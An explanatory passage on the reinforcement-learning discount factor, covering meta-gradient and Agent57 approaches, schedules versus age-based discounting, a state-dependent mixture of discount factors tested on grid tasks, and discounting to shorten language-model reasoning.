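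Zhongwen Xu, Hado van Hasselt and David Silver replaced the fixed schedule with meta-gradients in 2018. Their program updates the agent with the current gamma, then measures the updated agent on new experience, using a separate gamma that doesn't change. It then adjusts the training gamma in the direction that would have improved this result. The second gamma has to stay fixed, because a program that could change it might improve its score just by making the standard easier to meet. They tested the method on 57 Atari games for 200 million frames and reported the best results at the time.

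Agent57, which DeepMind introduced in 2020, trains a family of 32 policies that differ in how much they explore and in their gamma, which ranges from 0.99 to 0.9999. A separate program chooses one policy, and with it a gamma, for each episode, favouring policies that have recently earned the highest undiscounted scores. The many-horizon network of Fedus and colleagues instead combines its values with fixed weights. Agent57 was the first agent to exceed the human benchmark on all 57 games.

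### Why a schedule is not discounting by age

A schedule changes gamma as training progresses, while discounting by age changes the discount weights with the time step within an episode. In Moghimi and colleagues' example of discounting by age, the one-step factor rises from 1/2 at the first step to 10/11 at the tenth. This happens in every episode, however long the agent has trained, so the best action in a state can depend on the time step. OpenAI Five's schedule, by contrast, used essentially the same gamma for the first and last decisions of a match.

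| | Schedule over training | Discounting by age |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma or one-step factor within an episode | constant, or nearly so | changes from step to step |
| When a new episode starts | continues from the last value | returns to its first value |
| Once training stops | stays at the last value | still changes with age |
| Best policy | can be stationary | may depend on the time step |

Once training stops, an agent trained with a scheduled discount factor discounts exponentially and has no reason to reverse its plans. The distinction between an agent's age and its amount of training matters more if it learns throughout one long life without resets, because the two increase together.

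An agent whose gamma follows a schedule plans at each moment as if its current gamma would last, so it can reverse its plan if the schedule raises or lowers gamma before a planned choice comes due. If the same one-step discount factors were tied to fixed steps of the agent's life, its first plan would have included the later factors.

### A mixture that depends on the state

A single schedule can't suit tasks that need different horizons, and the best gamma isn't always high. Samiei and colleagues give an example where going left earns 10 points at once, while going right earns nothing, then 50, then −50. Going right is worth 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 only for gammas between about 0.28 and 0.72. Without discounting, left is better by 10 points. A schedule that raised gamma from 0 to 1 would therefore start the agent on the better choice, left, then switch it to right and back again.

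The agent learns a separate table of Q-values for each of ten discount factors from 0.5 to 1. A small network takes the current state as input and assigns a weight to each discount factor, and the agent acts on the weighted average of the Q-values. All ten tables evaluate the policy the agent actually follows, which avoids the error of averaging values that assume different later choices.

The agent trained on three grid tasks in sequence, with 4,000 episodes on each. Each task offered up to 40 points. Earlier tests on each task used one discount factor γ at a time to find which horizons worked well, with the horizon measured as 1/(1 − γ).

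| Task | What the agent must do | Horizons that worked best |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | collect 40 scattered items | 16 to 32 steps |
| Goal reaching | reach a goal worth 40 points and avoid lava | 32 to 512 steps |
| Four rooms | reach a prize worth 36 points before it disappears, then collect eight small rewards | 128 steps, with 32 to 64 close behind |

Over ten random seeds, the agent adapted to each task and earned between 36 and 40 points per episode. In the four rooms, it learned to collect the prize with every seed but often missed some of the small rewards. The weights only partly explain this success. On the first task, the network put most of its weight on gammas that had done well alone, and on the second it did so for all but two seeds. On the last task, it favoured one of the good gammas in only four of the nine seeds that Samiei and colleagues describe, and poor ones in the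 rest.

The agent reached the prize with those five seeds, even where an agent using only the favoured gamma had failed. Samiei and colleagues take this as a sign that the mixture learned something beyond the best single gamma. The result also means the weights are not a reliable guide to the horizon a task requires.

Whenever the task changed, the experimenters reset the agent's exploration and gave it a learning rate chosen for the new task, so it didn't have to detect the change itself. They did not compare the agent with other adaptive methods, such as meta-gradients.

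Gamma is again a training setting, because the network learns its weights from an undiscounted update, in which the goal is total reward. One of the ten gammas is 1. If the agent had learned the table for that gamma perfectly, giving it all the weight would satisfy the update exactly, so the lower gammas are useful only because the agent's estimates are imperfect.

### Training language models

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, the state is the text so far and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. In mathematics and programming, an automatic checker often gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. With a gamma of 1, the expected return is then the share of questions the model answers correctly.

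A gamma of 1 is a common choice for language models. OpenAI used no discount for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that it described in 2022. With a gamma of 0.99, a common value in games, a reward that arrives 1,000 tokens later has a weight of about 0.00004, so the first tokens of a long answer would receive almost no credit for its being correct.

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a gamma below 1 to make models reason more briefly. Long reasoning takes time and computing power, and reinforcement learning can lengthen it. The method discounts the reward for a correct answer according to the number of reasoning tokens, not counting the tokens that present the answer. It does not discount the separate reward for correct formatting.

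If p is the probability of a correct answer and L is the average length of the correct attempts, the discounted return for a gamma close to 1 is approximately

p[1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)]

As gamma approaches 1, length matters only in choosing between equally accurate models. With a lower gamma, the developer trades accuracy for brevity. Suppose one model answers 80 per cent of questions correctly in 1,000 tokens, and another answers 78 per cent correctly in 500. With a gamma of 0.9999, their returns are 0.724 and 0.742, so training favours the shorter, less accurate model. With a gamma of 0.99999, they are 0.792 and 0.776, so it favours the more accurate one. The returns are equal at a gamma of about 0.99995.

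The experiments used GRPO, an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same question. On GSM8K, MATH and other mathematics tests, the discounted models gave substantially shorter answers than an undiscounted model and matched its accuracy. The experimenters kept the total number of training tokens comparable, so the discounted models made more attempts during training. This makes the comparison fair in terms of computation, but the extra attempts may have helped preserve accuracy.

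This way of discounting also avoids the mismatch in policy-gradient methods. Suppose a correct answer takes K reasoning tokens. At token t, the reward is K − t tokens away, so its weight is γᴷ⁻ᵗ. Multiplying this by the missing outer factor, γᵗ, gives γᴷ for every token. Applying a discount of γᴷ to the whole answer therefore weights each token correctly, leaving aside GRPO's other adjustments.

The paper also interprets the discount as a small penalty per token, but the two differ when the answer is wrong. With a per-token penalty, a long wrong answer gets a lower reward than a short one. With discounting, every wrong answer gets a reward of 0 regardless of length, so the model isn't directly trained to give up early on a question it can't solve.

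In this case, gamma expresses part of the goal. The developer wants the finished model to use fewer tokens when reasoning, which a gamma of 1 would not encourage. A robot's designer, by contrast, would use a gamma of 1 if the robot learned as well with it. A model trained to use fewer tokens need not prefer money today to money next month.
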